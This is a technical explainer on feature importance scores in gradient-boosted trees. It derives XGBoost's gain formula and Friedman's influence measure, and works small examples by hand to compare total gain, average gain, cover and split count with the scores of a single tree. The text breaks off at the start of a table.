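# Feature importance in gradient-boosted trees: how scores add up over boosting rounds and how they compare with a single tree

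## How boosted trees are built and what an importance score measures

Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method for predicting a number or a category from a table of data. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, training each tree on the errors that the earlier trees left. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) gave the method its general form. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) described the software library that made it a standard tool. The paper reports that XGBoost was used in 17 of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015.

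A boosted model can contain thousands of tests on the input columns, so hardly anyone reads one in full. Libraries summarise the model with feature importance scores, one number per input column, which people use to rank the columns. The most common scores are by-products of training, so their meaning depends on how the trees grow.

### From one tree to a sum of trees

Each row of the data table is one case, such as a customer or a patient. One column, the target, is the value to predict, and the other columns are the features. A regression tree divides the rows into groups using splits, which are yes-or-no tests on one feature at a time, such as whether age is below 40. The answers lead each row to an end point, called a leaf, and the tree outputs the number at that leaf. Every possible row reaches exactly one leaf, so a tree is equivalent to a list of regions with one constant for each.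 The smallest useful tree, called a stump, has one split and two leaves.

Boosting starts without any tree, from one constant prediction for all rows. With squared-error loss Friedman's algorithm uses the mean of the target. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the library has estimated its starting constant from the targets since version 2.0.0. Training then repeats a boosting round:

1. For every row, compute the gradient and the Hessian of the loss at the current prediction.
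2. Grow a tree whose leaf values reduce the loss as far as possible, given those derivatives.
3. Multiply the leaf values by the learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Add the shrunken tree to the model and update the predictions.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Its gradient, g, is the first derivative with respect to the row's current prediction, and its Hessian, h, is the second derivative. For squared error in the form ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the target and ŷ the prediction, g = ŷ − y and h = 1. The negative gradient is then the residual, y − ŷ, and boosting fits each new tree to the current residuals. For a yes-or-no target, the usual choice is logistic loss. The sum of the trees is then a log-odds score that converts to a probability p, and XGBoost's source file *regression_loss.h* sets g = p − y and h = p(1 − p). The Hessian is 0.25 for a row predicted at 0.5 and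 about 0.01 for one at 0.99, so rows with confident predictions carry little weight in the next tree. With more than two classes, each round usually adds one tree per class.

The learning rate largely determines how many trees the model needs. Friedman tested it on 5,000 simulated rows with ten features, using trees of 11 leaves. At a learning rate of 1, the best model had 15 trees, and its average error was 48% of the error of the best constant prediction. At 0.06, the best model had 326 trees, and its error was 32% of that baseline. A tree with 11 leaves has ten splits, so this more accurate model had 3,260 splits. The improvement was clear, but Friedman could not fully explain it. XGBoost's default learning rate is 0.3.

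### The leaf value and the gain

Step 2 leaves open which tree to grow and which numbers to put in its leaves. Chen and Guestrin derive both from a single objective. Let f be the new tree, with T leaves and the value wⱼ at leaf j. The tree should make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ loss(yᵢ, ŷᵢ + f(xᵢ)) + γT + ½λ Σ wⱼ²

Here xᵢ holds the features of row i and ŷᵢ is its current prediction. The other two terms are a fixed penalty γ for each leaf and a penalty on large leaf values, with strength λ. XGBoost's defaults are γ = 0 and λ = 1.

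For most losses this sum has no simple minimum. Chen and Guestrin therefore replace each row's loss by its second-order approximation around the current prediction. After dropping the part that does not depend on the new tree, they have

Σ [gᵢ f(xᵢ) + ½hᵢ f(xᵢ)²] + γT + ½λ Σ wⱼ²

All rows in a leaf receive the same value, so the sum over rows becomes a sum over leaves. Write Gⱼ for the sum of the gradients in leaf j and Hⱼ for the sum of the Hessians:

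Σ [Gⱼwⱼ + ½(Hⱼ + λ)wⱼ²] + γT

Each leaf now has its own quadratic, and setting the derivative Gⱼ + (Hⱼ + λ)wⱼ to zero gives the best leaf value:

wⱼ = −Gⱼ / (Hⱼ + λ)

Putting this value back into the quadratic shows that the leaf lowers the objective by ½Gⱼ²/(Hⱼ + λ), before the price γ. A split replaces one leaf by two. Its gain is what the left and right leaves achieve together, minus what the undivided leaf would have achieved, minus the price of one extra leaf:

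Gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

The subscripts L and R mark the rows that go left and right, and G and H without a subscript are the sums over both sides.

There are too many possible trees to try them all, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with all the rows in one leaf, evaluates the gain of the candidate splits on every feature, makes the split with the highest gain, and repeats the process in the two new leaves. To find the best threshold for a feature, it sorts the rows by that feature and scans them once from left to right, updating G_L and H_L as it goes. By default, XGBoost now saves time by first grouping each feature's values into at most 256 bins.

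Completing the square in the second-order objective shows that, up to a constant, each row contributes ½hᵢ(f(xᵢ) + gᵢ/hᵢ)², so the new tree is a weighted least-squares fit to the values −gᵢ/hᵢ with weights hᵢ. (Chen and Guestrin mistakenly omit the minus sign from these values, though their leaf formula includes it.) Friedman's classification procedure instead grows each tree by ordinary least squares on the negative gradients, then uses the second derivatives to set the leaf values. Friedman observed that equal weights favour splits that put similar numbers of rows on each side, whereas Hessian weights favour splits that balance the sums of p(1 − p). Newer software still varies in which method it uses. According to Google's *Gradient boosting (optional unit)*, Google's YDF library always uses the Hessian to set leaf values but uses it to choose splits only if the user turns that option on.

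### What a gain amounts to under squared error

With squared error and λ = γ = 0 the formula reduces to something familiar. Take a group of n rows with residuals r = y − ŷ and mean residual r̄. Since g = −r and h = 1, G is −n r̄ and H is n, so G²/H equals n r̄². If the group forms one leaf, the best leaf value is r̄, and the squared residuals that remain add up to Σr² − n r̄². If a split divides the group, what remains is Σr² − n_L r̄_L² − n_R r̄_R². The fall from one to the other is

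n_L r̄_L² + n_R r̄_R² − n r̄²

which is exactly the expression in the square brackets of the gain formula. The gain is half the fall in the sum of squared residuals. The same quantity also equals (n_L n_R / n)(r̄_L − r̄_R)², the criterion that Friedman uses for regression trees. In that form it is easy to see what makes a split valuable: a large difference between the two sides, and plenty of rows on both.

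Three rows with residuals −2, −1 and 3 are enough to check this. Their squared residuals add up to 14. Splitting the first two rows from the third gives leaf values of −1.5 and 3, which reduces the sum by 13.5 to 0.5. The gain is half of that reduction, 6.75. With λ = 1, the gain of the same split drops to 3.75 because the penalty affects leaves with few rows most.

The gain formula does not include the learning rate, so gain describes the full step, although the model takes only part of it. At η = 0.3 (with λ still 0), the leaf values in the example shrink to −0.45 and 0.9, and the squared residuals fall by 6.885, which is 51% of 13.5. Later rounds can then add gain by reducing the error that remains.

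The gain a library reports is likely to differ from the value these formulas give. In *how is xgboost quality calculated*, a 2015 Stack Overflow thread, dataShrimp calculated a gain of 2,002.848 for the first split of a small mushroom classifier, but XGBoost reported 4,000.53. The numbers differed because XGBoost's source code omitted the factor ½, did not subtract γ, and set λ to 1 by default, although the documentation gave the default as 0. In version 3.0.4, *split_evaluator.h*, a file for one of XGBoost's hardware plug-ins, still scores a node as G²/(H + λ), without the ½. XGBoost's tutorial, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, keeps the ½ but defines squared error without one, so g = 2(ŷ − y) and h = 2, and its formula gives the full reduction in squared residuals.

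Omitting the factor of ½ doubles every feature's score, so the ranking stays the same. Subtracting γ from each split's gain could change the ranking, because it would lower the score of a feature with many small splits far more than that of a feature with one large split.

### Three questions that a score might answer

Readers may take a feature's place at the top of an importance chart to mean that training used the feature heavily, that the fitted model's output depends on it, or that it predicts the target in the world. One of these can be true without the others.

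Suppose a firm charges one unit for service A and one unit for service B. Of its four customers, one bought nothing, one bought only A, one bought only B and one bought both, so their bills are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The table has the features A and B, plus a feature "any", which is 1 for a customer who bought at least one service. We train stumps on the bills with squared error, λ = γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1. The starting constant is the mean bill, 1, and the squared residuals add up to 2.

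| Round | Feature | Fall in squared residuals | Effect of "any" on the prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 2 | A | 0.111 | 1.333 |
| 3 | B | 0.111 | 1.333 |
| 4 | any | 0.148 | 0.889 |

The first round splits on "any" because no other single split brings the predictions as close to the bills. After the next two rounds add A and B, the model overstates the effect of "any", and a stump on "any" in round 4 reduces that effect by a third. The three-round cycle then repeats, and each residual is two-thirds of its size one cycle earlier. Over many rounds, the effect of "any" shrinks toward zero and the model approaches A + B, which is how the firm computes its bills.

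The usual importance score, total gain, nevertheless adds up the gains of all splits on a feature over all trees, so a split that undoes an earlier one still counts in full. In the limit, "any" holds 80% of the total gain, and A and B hold 10% each. These shares accurately describe what training used but badly misrepresent what the finished model depends on. Whether "any" helps predict the actual bill depends on what else is available. It removes two-thirds of the squared error by itself but adds nothing once A and B are known.

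Friedman introduced importance scores as a guide to the inputs that contribute most to variation in the model's output. Such tools can inform us about the real relationship between the inputs and the outcome only to the extent that the model at least roughly reflects it.

That condition matters because the fall in squared error, (n_L n_R / n)(r̄_L − r̄_R)², is never negative and is zero only when the two sides have exactly the same mean residual. In a finite sample the two means almost always differ, even when the feature has no connection with the target. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, prove the corresponding result for gradient-boosted trees in general, provided there are no λ and γ penalties. A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that a feature carries any information.

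### Whole models, single predictions and single trees

Total gain is a global score, with one value per feature for the whole model. A local score describes one prediction; SHAP values, for instance, divide a single prediction among the features. The two can differ greatly. In a model of loan defaults, a past bankruptcy may dominate the prediction for the few applicants who have one and barely change it for everyone else. Its total gain is one moderate number that describes neither group well, so a bank that has to explain a particular refusal needs a local score.

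People want global rankings for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues say that total gain is often used to explain a model's predictions, and they test it for feature selection, where low-scoring features are candidates for removal. Friedman used importance to decide which features to plot, because nobody can look at plots of every variable and combination of variables. These uses need only the order of the features, and mostly just which ones rank highest.

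A single decision tree is a natural check on such a ranking because a person can read it directly. A tree of depth three has at most seven splits, and anyone can follow a row from the top to its leaf and see which features the splits used. Stanford's lecture slides *Tree-based Methods* recommend trees as simple and useful for interpretation, but add that they typically cannot compete with the best methods on prediction accuracy. If a single tree ranked the features in the same order as the ensemble, a reader could learn the ranking from the tree and use the ensemble for predictions.

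The gain formula applies unchanged to a single tree, so the two sets of scores are directly comparable. For the four customers, a full tree splits on "any" first and then on the two services. "Any" receives 67% of the gain, one service 25% and the other 8%, with an arbitrary tie-break deciding which service gets the larger share. The tree and the boosted stumps both rank "any" first, but their predictions depend on it differently. Suppose "any" is changed from 1 to 0 for the customer who bought both services, although no real record could look like this. The tree's prediction drops from 2 to 0, while the boosted model still predicts 2 after enough rounds.

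## Friedman's 2001 definition: one tree's score averaged over all trees

Total gain is, up to a constant factor, a score that Friedman defined in section 8.1 of the 2001 paper. Friedman started from a measure of influence for smooth functions. That measure does not work for trees, so Friedman replaced it with an existing measure for single trees, which is a sum over the tree's splits, and averaged it over the boosting rounds.

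### A measure based on slopes

For a smooth model output F(x), the measure of feature j's influence (equation 43 in the published paper) is

Iⱼ = √( E[(∂F/∂xⱼ)²] · var(xⱼ) )

The slope ∂F/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature j changes and the other features stay the same. Squaring the slope keeps positive and negative values from cancelling when E averages over the rows. Multiplying by the variance cancels the feature's units. If a distance column changes from kilometres to metres, the slope becomes 1,000 times smaller and the standard deviation 1,000 times larger, so the influence stays the same.

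Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output, also uses the average squared slope. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012) defines it without the variance factor. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) explains that when the features are independent, a multiple of this average is an upper bound on a feature's total effect. The total effect is the output variance that remains, on average, when all the other features are fixed. For normally distributed features, the multiplier is the feature's variance, so the bound equals Iⱼ².

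A tree's output is a step function, with zero slope inside every region and an undefined slope at the thresholds, so the formula captures none of the tree's effect. Smoothing the steps does not help. If a ramp of width w replaces a step of height d, the squared slope on the ramp is d²/w², and the fraction of rows on the ramp is roughly proportional to w. The average squared slope is therefore roughly proportional to d²/w, which grows without limit as the ramp narrows.

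### A sum over splits

Friedman's substitute comes from Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, whose 1984 book introduced CART, a standard method for growing single trees. For a tree T with J leaves, and therefore J − 1 splits, the score of feature j (equation 44) is

Îⱼ²(T) = Σ îₜ² · 1(vₜ = j), summed over the splits t = 1, …, J − 1

Here vₜ is the feature that split t uses, so the factor 1(vₜ = j) keeps only the splits on feature j. The term îₜ² is the improvement in squared error, which is twice the gain when λ = γ = 0. For M boosted trees, Friedman averages the single-tree scores (equation 45):

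Îⱼ² = (1/M) Σ Îⱼ²(Tₘ), summed over the trees m = 1, …, M

The number of trees, M, is the same for every feature, so this average gives the same ranking and the same importance shares as a plain sum over all trees. Average gain instead divides a feature's total gain by the number of splits on that feature, so it can rank the features differently.

With squared-error loss, îₜ² is the reduction in the model's squared error. With other losses, it measures how well a split fits the negative gradients and does not directly measure the reduction in the loss.

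Friedman's technical report of February 1999, which is still online, contains the same argument with the formulas numbered (39) to (44) instead of (43) to (48).

### Squared influence and its square root

Improvements in squared error are in squared units, so Friedman treats their sum as squared influence and takes the square root to match equation 43. Breiman and colleagues had used the sum itself as the influence. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking, but it changes the shares. In the example of the four customers' bills, it lowers the share of "any" from 80% to 59%.

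Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, also take the square root, then scale the scores so that the top feature scores 100. Their chapter *Boosting and Additive Trees* applies this to house values in 20,460 Californian neighbourhoods. Median income has the highest score, and longitude, latitude and average occupancy each have roughly half of it. On the squared scale, which XGBoost's total gain uses, each would have about a quarter of median income's score. A reader comparing two importance charts therefore needs to know which scale each uses.

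With more than two classes, taking the square root can change the ranking of features. Friedman first computes a score for each class from the trees that belong to it (equation 49), then averages over the classes. In the 2001 paper he averages the roots, whereas the textbook formula averages the squares and then takes the root. Suppose there are three classes, and feature A has squared influences of 9, 0 and 0 while feature B has 2, 2 and 2. Averaging the squares ranks A first, by 3 to 2, but averaging the roots ranks B first, by 1.41 to 1.

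The scores for individual classes can be more informative than either average. In the textbook's model of shoppers' occupations, age is among the top three features for recognising retired people, students and professionals, but ranks 11th of 13 for homemakers.

### The test on a linear target

Friedman writes that the motivation for equations 44 and 45 "is based purely on heuristic arguments". As a partial justification, the paper checks them in the simplest case, a linear target

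F*(x) = a₀ + Σ aⱼxⱼ

with uncorrelated features that all have the same variance. The slope for feature j is aⱼ everywhere, so equation 43 gives |aⱼ|, apart from a factor that all features share.

The simulation used ten features with coefficients −1, 2, −3 and so on up to 10. Friedman describes it as similar to the paper's other simulations. Those had independent normal features, 5,000 training rows, another 2,500 rows for choosing the number of trees, trees with 11 leaves and a learning rate of 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio was 1, so the noise was on average as large as the noise-free target's distance from its median. If the noise was normal, as in most of the other simulations, half of the target column's variance was unpredictable.

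Friedman repeated the test on ten random samples and set the top feature's score to 100 each time.

| Size of coefficient | Score expected from \|aⱼ\| | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 90 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 80 | 80.0 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 70 | 69.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 60 | 62.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 51.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 40.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 31.3 | 2.9 |
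| 2 | 20 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.0 | 3.2 |

All ten trials ranked the ten features correctly, and the mean scores are close to the expected ones. The largest gap is for the weakest feature, which averages 13 instead of 10. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. More plausibly, splits that only fit noise still add to a feature's score, and this is most visible where the true score is small.

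### Why the sum recovers the coefficients

For boosting, the result can be derived in a slightly simpler case. With squared error and no penalties, a tree shrunk by the learning rate η lowers the training error by 2η − η² times the total improvement from its splits, which is the 51% from the three-row example when η = 0.3. Suppose the trees are stumps, the features are independent and the target is a sum of functions of one feature each. A split on one feature then leaves the error due to the other features unchanged, apart from sampling noise. Once the model has learned feature j's part of the target, the splits on j have removed all the variance of that part, so their improvements per row add up to that variance divided by 2η − η². For a linear target the variance is aⱼ² var(xⱼ), the square of Friedman's ideal measure, and the divisor is the same for every feature.

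The argument for a single tree took longer to arrive. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that equation 44, divided by the number of rows, converges to the right values for additive targets with independent, uniformly distributed features. The linear case shows how. In any region, the best split halves the feature with the largest product of |aⱼ| and the region's width along that feature. If the width is 1, the split lowers the variance by aⱼ²/16. The next splits on the same feature halve each half, and together they contribute a quarter as much. Continuing in this way gives

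(aⱼ²/16)(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = aⱼ²/12

The variance of a uniform feature between 0 and 1 is 1/12, so the limit is again aⱼ² var(xⱼ).

In this setting, all sufficiently deep trees give the same scores in the limit, but a single tree may need far more depth than the data allow. Consider Friedman's ten coefficients with uniform features. Under Scornet's rule, a branch would not split on the weakest feature until it had halved the two strongest features four times each and the others between one and three times. That makes 25 splits, after which the branch holds one row in 33 million. With 5,000 rows, repeated halving leaves about one row after 12 splits, so a single tree would use the weakest feature only by chance. Boosting uses the weak features much sooner because each new tree works on the residuals. As the model accounts for the strong features, their remaining effects become smaller than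 those of the weak ones.

Scornet's proof relies on the tree's predictions converging to the true target function. *Nonparametric Variable Screening with Optimal Decision Stumps* (2020) notes that this convergence was known only for additive targets. Its results suggest that tree-based scores can still identify the relevant features when the tree predicts poorly.

### What the linear test leaves out

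Friedman's linear target has no interactions, so the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. Scornet uses a product of features to show how interactions can distort a single tree's scores. Let the target be 4x₁x₂, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The features play identical roles, so either gives an equally good first split. Suppose the tree splits on x₁ at 0.5 and then on x₂ at 0.5 on both sides. The first split lowers the variance by 0.25, and the next two lower it by 0.3125 in total. At this depth x₂ scores 25% more than x₁ only because it came second, and reversing the order would reverse the scores. Scornet concludes that with interactions a meaningful score requires averaging over many trees.

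Real data often have interactions. In the Californian housing model, house age ranks fifth of eight features in importance, yet the average prediction barely changes with age. Hastie and colleagues found that age matters a great deal where average occupancy is below two people per house and hardly at all elsewhere. The importance score reflects this effect even though the average prediction barely does, but a single number per feature cannot show where the effect occurs.

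The simulation also had no irrelevant features, since even the smallest coefficient was 1, so it cannot show what score such a feature would receive. In a single tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one row, the scores add up to the entire variance of the target, including noise, and Scornet warns against using the scores of such trees. At Friedman's noise level, about half of the total score would come from noise.

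A feature's share of that credit depends partly on its type. A yes-or-no feature allows only one split. *Just add noise* (2026) proves that, in an additive model with independent features, the gain of that split converges to the variance the feature explains. If a fully grown tree makes this split first and its only other feature is continuous, all later splits use the continuous feature, which therefore collects all the remaining noise. Friedman's ten features had the same distribution, so none had this kind of advantage.

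### Correlated features and surrogate splits

The features in the test were also uncorrelated. When two features carry nearly the same information, a tree may split on one where the other would have worked almost as well. The feature left out then gets a low score even though it is useful, a problem known as masking.

Breiman and colleagues addressed masking with surrogate splits. After choosing the best split, CART searches the other features for splits that send the rows nearly the same way. If the chosen split tests whether income is below 40,000, a surrogate might test whether the person left school before 18. When a row's income is missing, CART can use the schooling split to direct the row instead. CART's importance score also credits a feature with the improvements of its surrogate splits, so a feature can score well without appearing in the tree. Equation 44 is the simpler version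 without this credit. Some current software still includes a form of this credit. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the model summary in CART® Regression* counts a feature's improvements as a surrogate when another variable has a missing value.

Friedman left surrogates out of the boosted score, arguing that they matter most for single trees, where the number of leaves limits how many features can be used. In one of the paper's examples, a model of 500 six-leaf trees predicts the titanium content of garnets from 11 features. A single six-leaf tree has five splits, so at least six of the features must score zero, whereas the boosted model has 2,500 splits. Hastie and colleagues add that shrinkage makes masking much less of a problem. A small learning rate leaves most of the error uncorrected after each round, so a correlated feature can still be chosen for a later split.

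More splits raise a masked feature's score only if that feature sometimes has the highest gain. An exact copy of another column ties with it every time, and if the software always picks the first column in a tie, the copy scores zero however many rounds the training runs. With surrogate splits, the copy would score the same as the original.

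## A four-row model worked by hand: gain, cover and split count in XGBoost

XGBoost's total gain is the sum that Friedman's definition divides by the number of trees. The library offers four other scores, and the scores can rank the features differently. Four rows of data are enough to compute all five by hand.

### How XGBoost adds up the scores

During training, XGBoost stores the gain and cover of every split. Cover is the sum of the Hessians of all the rows that reach the split. In *tree_model.h*, the XGBoost source file that defines a tree, the variable for gain is loss_chg and the variable for cover is sum_hess.

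A routine in Chen's *gbtree.h* later turns these numbers into importance scores:

1. Set a count and a sum to zero for every feature.
2. Go through every tree from the top down, and at each split add 1 to the count of the feature it uses.
3. At the same split, add the stored gain to that feature's sum, or the stored cover if the user asked for a cover score.
4. For the average scores, divide each feature's sum by its count.
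5. Return the scores of all features that have at least one split.

The routine computes the scores from the numbers stored in the model, so it needs no data. If a firm trained the model on last year's customers, the scores describe those customers, even if the firm now applies the model to different ones.

The routine counts all trees equally. When the target has several classes, it adds up the scores from the trees of all the classes. In the earlier three-class example, feature A would score 9 and feature B would score 6.

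Early stopping ends training when the error on separate validation rows no longer improves. According to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, the training function then returns the model from the last round, not the best one. The count and the other scores therefore also include the trees built after the best round, unless the user removes them first.

### Four rounds on four rows

The table has two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. Its rows are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with targets −4, −2, 2 and 4. The target equals 6x₁ + 2x₂ − 4, so it rises by 6 when x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and by 2 when x₂ does.

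Training uses stumps, squared error, a learning rate of 0.5 and no penalties (λ = γ = 0). It starts from a prediction of 0, which is also the mean of the targets. The squared residuals add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Gain here is the fall in their sum, without the factor ½, because XGBoost stores it that way.

Round 1 has only two possible splits. Splitting on x₁ puts −4 and −2 on one side and 2 and 4 on the other. The means are −3 and 3, so the gain is 2 × 9 + 2 × 9 = 36. Splitting on x₂ puts −4 and 2 on one side and −2 and 4 on the other. The means are −1 and 1, so the gain is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. XGBoost splits on x₁ and stores the gain of 36. It then halves the leaf values to −1.5 and 1.5 and adds them to the predictions, which leaves residuals of −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5.

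| Round | Residuals before the round | Gain from x₁ | Gain from x₂ | Split on | Squared residuals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4, −2, 2, 4 | 36 | 4 | x₁ | 13 |
| 2 | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 9 | 4 | x₁ | 6.25 |
| 3 | −1.75, 0.25, −0.25, 1.75 | 2.25 | 4 | x₂ | 3.25 |
| 4 | −1.25, −0.25, 0.25, 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 | x₁ | 1.5625 |

Each split on x₁ halves the part of x₁'s effect that the model has not yet fitted. Gain depends on the square of that part, so the next split on x₁ can gain only a quarter as much. A split on x₁ does not change the mean residual on either side of x₂, so the gain available from x₂ stays at 4, and x₂ is the better choice by round 3.

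After four rounds, the routine returns these scores:

| Score | Name in XGBoost | Question it answers | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | weight | How often did training split on the feature? | 3 | 1 |
| Total gain | total_gain | How much did all its splits gain together? | 47.25 | 4 |
| Average gain | gain | How much did a typical split on it gain? | 15.75 | 4 |
| Total cover | total_cover | How many rows did its splits divide, counting a row once per split? | 12 | 4 |
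| Average cover | cover | How many rows did a typical split on it divide? | 4 | 4 |

The two names most likely to cause trouble are "gain", which means the average, and "weight", which has nothing to do with the weights of leaves or rows. (The wording for cover applies to squared error. Other losses weight the rows by their Hessians.)

Feature x₁ never ranks below x₂, but the result ranges from a tie to a lead of almost 12 to 1. The features tie on average cover because every stump splits all four rows, which also makes total cover four times the split count. Neither cover nor split count depends on how much a split improved the predictions.

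### Ten rounds, and a single tree

From round 3 onwards, the splits alternate between the two features. Each split on a feature reduces its gain to a quarter of the previous value, which is always less than the other feature's gain. After ten rounds, x₁ has six splits and x₂ has four.

A single tree can fit the same data exactly. It splits first on x₁, with a gain of 36. It then splits both branches on x₂, separating −4 from −2 on the left and 2 from 4 on the right. Each of these splits has a gain of 2.

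| Score | Ten rounds: x₁ | Ten rounds: x₂ | Single tree: x₁ | Single tree: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total gain | 47.99 | 5.31 | 36 | 4 |
| Average gain | 8.00 | 1.33 | 36 | 2 |
| Total cover | 24 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Average cover | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" in half the rows has a variance of ¼, so x₁ contributes 6² × ¼ = 9 to the variance of the target and x₂ contributes 2² × ¼ = 1. Their true shares are therefore 90% and 10%. Total gain gives x₁ 92% after four rounds, 90.03% after ten and exactly 90% in the single tree. Average gain gives it 80%, 86% and 95% in the same three cases.

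Split count does worse. In the boosted model, x₁ at first leads x₂ by 3 splits to 1, but later by only 6 to 4. The ratio would keep moving towards a tie, because late splits on effects the model has almost fully fitted count as much as the first ones. The single tree splits once on x₁ and then on x₂ in each half, so split count ranks x₂ first. The count favours features low down in a tree, where there are more places to split. On this small dataset, the single tree and the boosted model rank the features the same way by total gain but differently by split count.

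XGBoost eventually stops splitting because its code sets a fixed minimum gain of 0.000001 for a split, as the user thvasilo explains in the forum thread *Meaning of kRtEps*. With this limit, the four-row model stops after 24 rounds, with 13 splits on x₁ and 11 on x₂.

### Why the gains add up to more than the loss

After ten rounds, the stored gains add up to 53.3, although the squared residuals totaled only 40 at the start. The learning rate causes the excess because XGBoost stores the gain for a full step and shrinks the step only afterwards. AMD's *Exploring XGBoost*, a guide to the library's source code, confirms this.

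The size of the excess follows from the factor 2η − η², which already appeared in the explanation of Friedman's test. To derive it, take a leaf with n rows whose residuals r have the mean r̄. The full leaf value is r̄, but the model adds only ηr̄. The squared residuals in the leaf become

Σ(r − ηr̄)² = Σr² − 2ηn r̄² + η²n r̄²

They fall by η(2 − η) times n r̄², and n r̄² is the fall from a full step. The factor is the same in every leaf, so it applies to the whole tree. If the residuals average zero over all rows, as they do here, the full step is worth exactly the sum of the tree's gains. Adding up the rounds gives

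starting loss − remaining loss = η(2 − η) × sum of all stored gains

The stored gains are 1/(η(2 − η)) times the actual fall in loss, so at η = 0.5 the fall is 0.75 times the total gain. After four rounds the stored gains total 51.25, and the loss has fallen by 0.75 × 51.25 = 38.4375, from 40 to 1.5625. As the remaining loss approaches zero, the total gain approaches 40/0.75 ≈ 53.3.

When the residuals do not average zero, part of each step moves all predictions by the same amount, and no feature gets credit for that part. Suppose every target were 10 higher and training still started at 0. The leaves of the first tree would be 7 and 13 instead of −3 and 3, but the stored gain would still be 36, because the gain formula subtracts the score of the unsplit leaf.

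The effect of the learning rate on stored gain is large at the values that people commonly use:

| Learning rate η | Part of the gain that the model realises | Sum of stored gains after long training | First round that splits on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 53.3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 78.4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 210.5 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | 2,010 | 111 |

Raw total gains are therefore not comparable between models with different learning rates, but each feature's share of the total is, provided that training has run long enough. The factor is the same for both features and cancels, so x₁ ends up with 90% of the total gain at any of these learning rates (ignoring the lower limit on gain).

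A useful feature may be missing from the importance scores when the training run is short and the learning rate is low. At η = 0.1, the first eleven rounds all split on x₁, so a model with ten rounds has a total gain of 166 for x₁ and no entry for x₂. With more rounds, the model would also split on x₂.

Sun (2022), in *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*, proved that for squared error, a feature's total gain in a tree is a sum over all rows divided by the learning rate η. Each row's term in the sum is its residual before the round multiplied by the amount that the feature's splits add to its prediction.

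In round 1 the residuals are −4, −2, 2 and 4, and the split on x₁ adds −1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 to the predictions. Multiplying each residual by its update gives 6, 3, 3 and 6, which add up to 18. Dividing by η = 0.5 undoes the shrinkage and gives 36. A feature therefore has a high total gain when its splits moved the predictions in the direction of the errors at the time. Sun shows that this also holds with a penalty λ.

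The formula assumes that η stays constant, but XGBoost lets users change it from round to round. A split with a stored gain of 4 then lowers the loss by 3 in a round with η = 0.5 and by 0.76 in a round with η = 0.1. Total gain counts each split as 4, so even the features' shares of total gain no longer reflect how much of the loss each feature removed.

For losses other than squared error, the factor η(2 − η) applies to the second-order approximation that XGBoost minimises in each round. The actual loss falls by a somewhat different amount.

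### Whether ½ and the penalties enter the stored gain

As dataShrimp's calculation showed, the stored gain leaves out the ½ and γ in the published formula. For the first split of the four-row model, that formula would give 18, half of the 36 that XGBoost stores. Sun's definition of gain also leaves out both terms. XGBoost's *Tree Methods* warns that the implementations differ in places from the pure mathematical description.

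XGBoost applies the penalty γ later, when it prunes the tree. In version 1.5.1, the code in Chen's *updater_prune.cc* starts with the splits that have a leaf on both sides and compares the stored gain of each with γ. If the gain is too small, it turns the split back into a leaf and moves up to the split above. The splits that remain keep their full stored gain, and those removed add nothing to any score. Because pruning works upwards from the leaves, a weak split stays in the tree if there is a strong enough split below it.

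With γ = 3, the first three rounds still store gains of 36, 9 and 4. The best split in round 4 has a gain of only 2.25, so XGBoost removes it. This leaves a single leaf with the value 0, which doesn't change the predictions, so every later round has the same outcome. The final totals are 45 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which gives x₁ a share of 92%. If XGBoost subtracted γ from every stored gain, the totals would be 39 and 1, and x₁'s share would be 97.5%.

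The missing ½ matters for anyone who sets γ by the published formula. The x₂ split in round 3 has a gain of 4, so XGBoost keeps it at γ = 3. With the ½, the gain would be 2 and the split would be rejected. A given γ in XGBoost is therefore only as strict as half that value in the formula.

The penalty λ affects the stored gain. With the default λ of 1, the four-row model's first gain is 24 instead of 36, because the leaf values shrink from −3 and 3 to −2 and 2 before the learning rate applies. The first split on x₂ then comes in round 4 instead of round 3. Over many rounds, the totals approach 43.2 and 4.8. The shares are still 90% and 10%, but only because every split in this model has two rows on each side.

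XGBoost has one more penalty, α, which is 0 by default. The code that evaluates splits in XGBoost 3.0.4 reduces the size of each gradient sum by α before squaring it. This reduces the gain of weak features by a larger proportion. With α = 1 and λ = 0, the gains available in round 1 would be 25 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, instead of 36 and 4.

### When average gain and total gain disagree

In the four-row model both kinds of gain rank x₁ first. They can easily disagree when one feature has many more splits than another. Suppose a model of house prices contains the following splits:

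| Feature | Split count | Total gain | Average gain |
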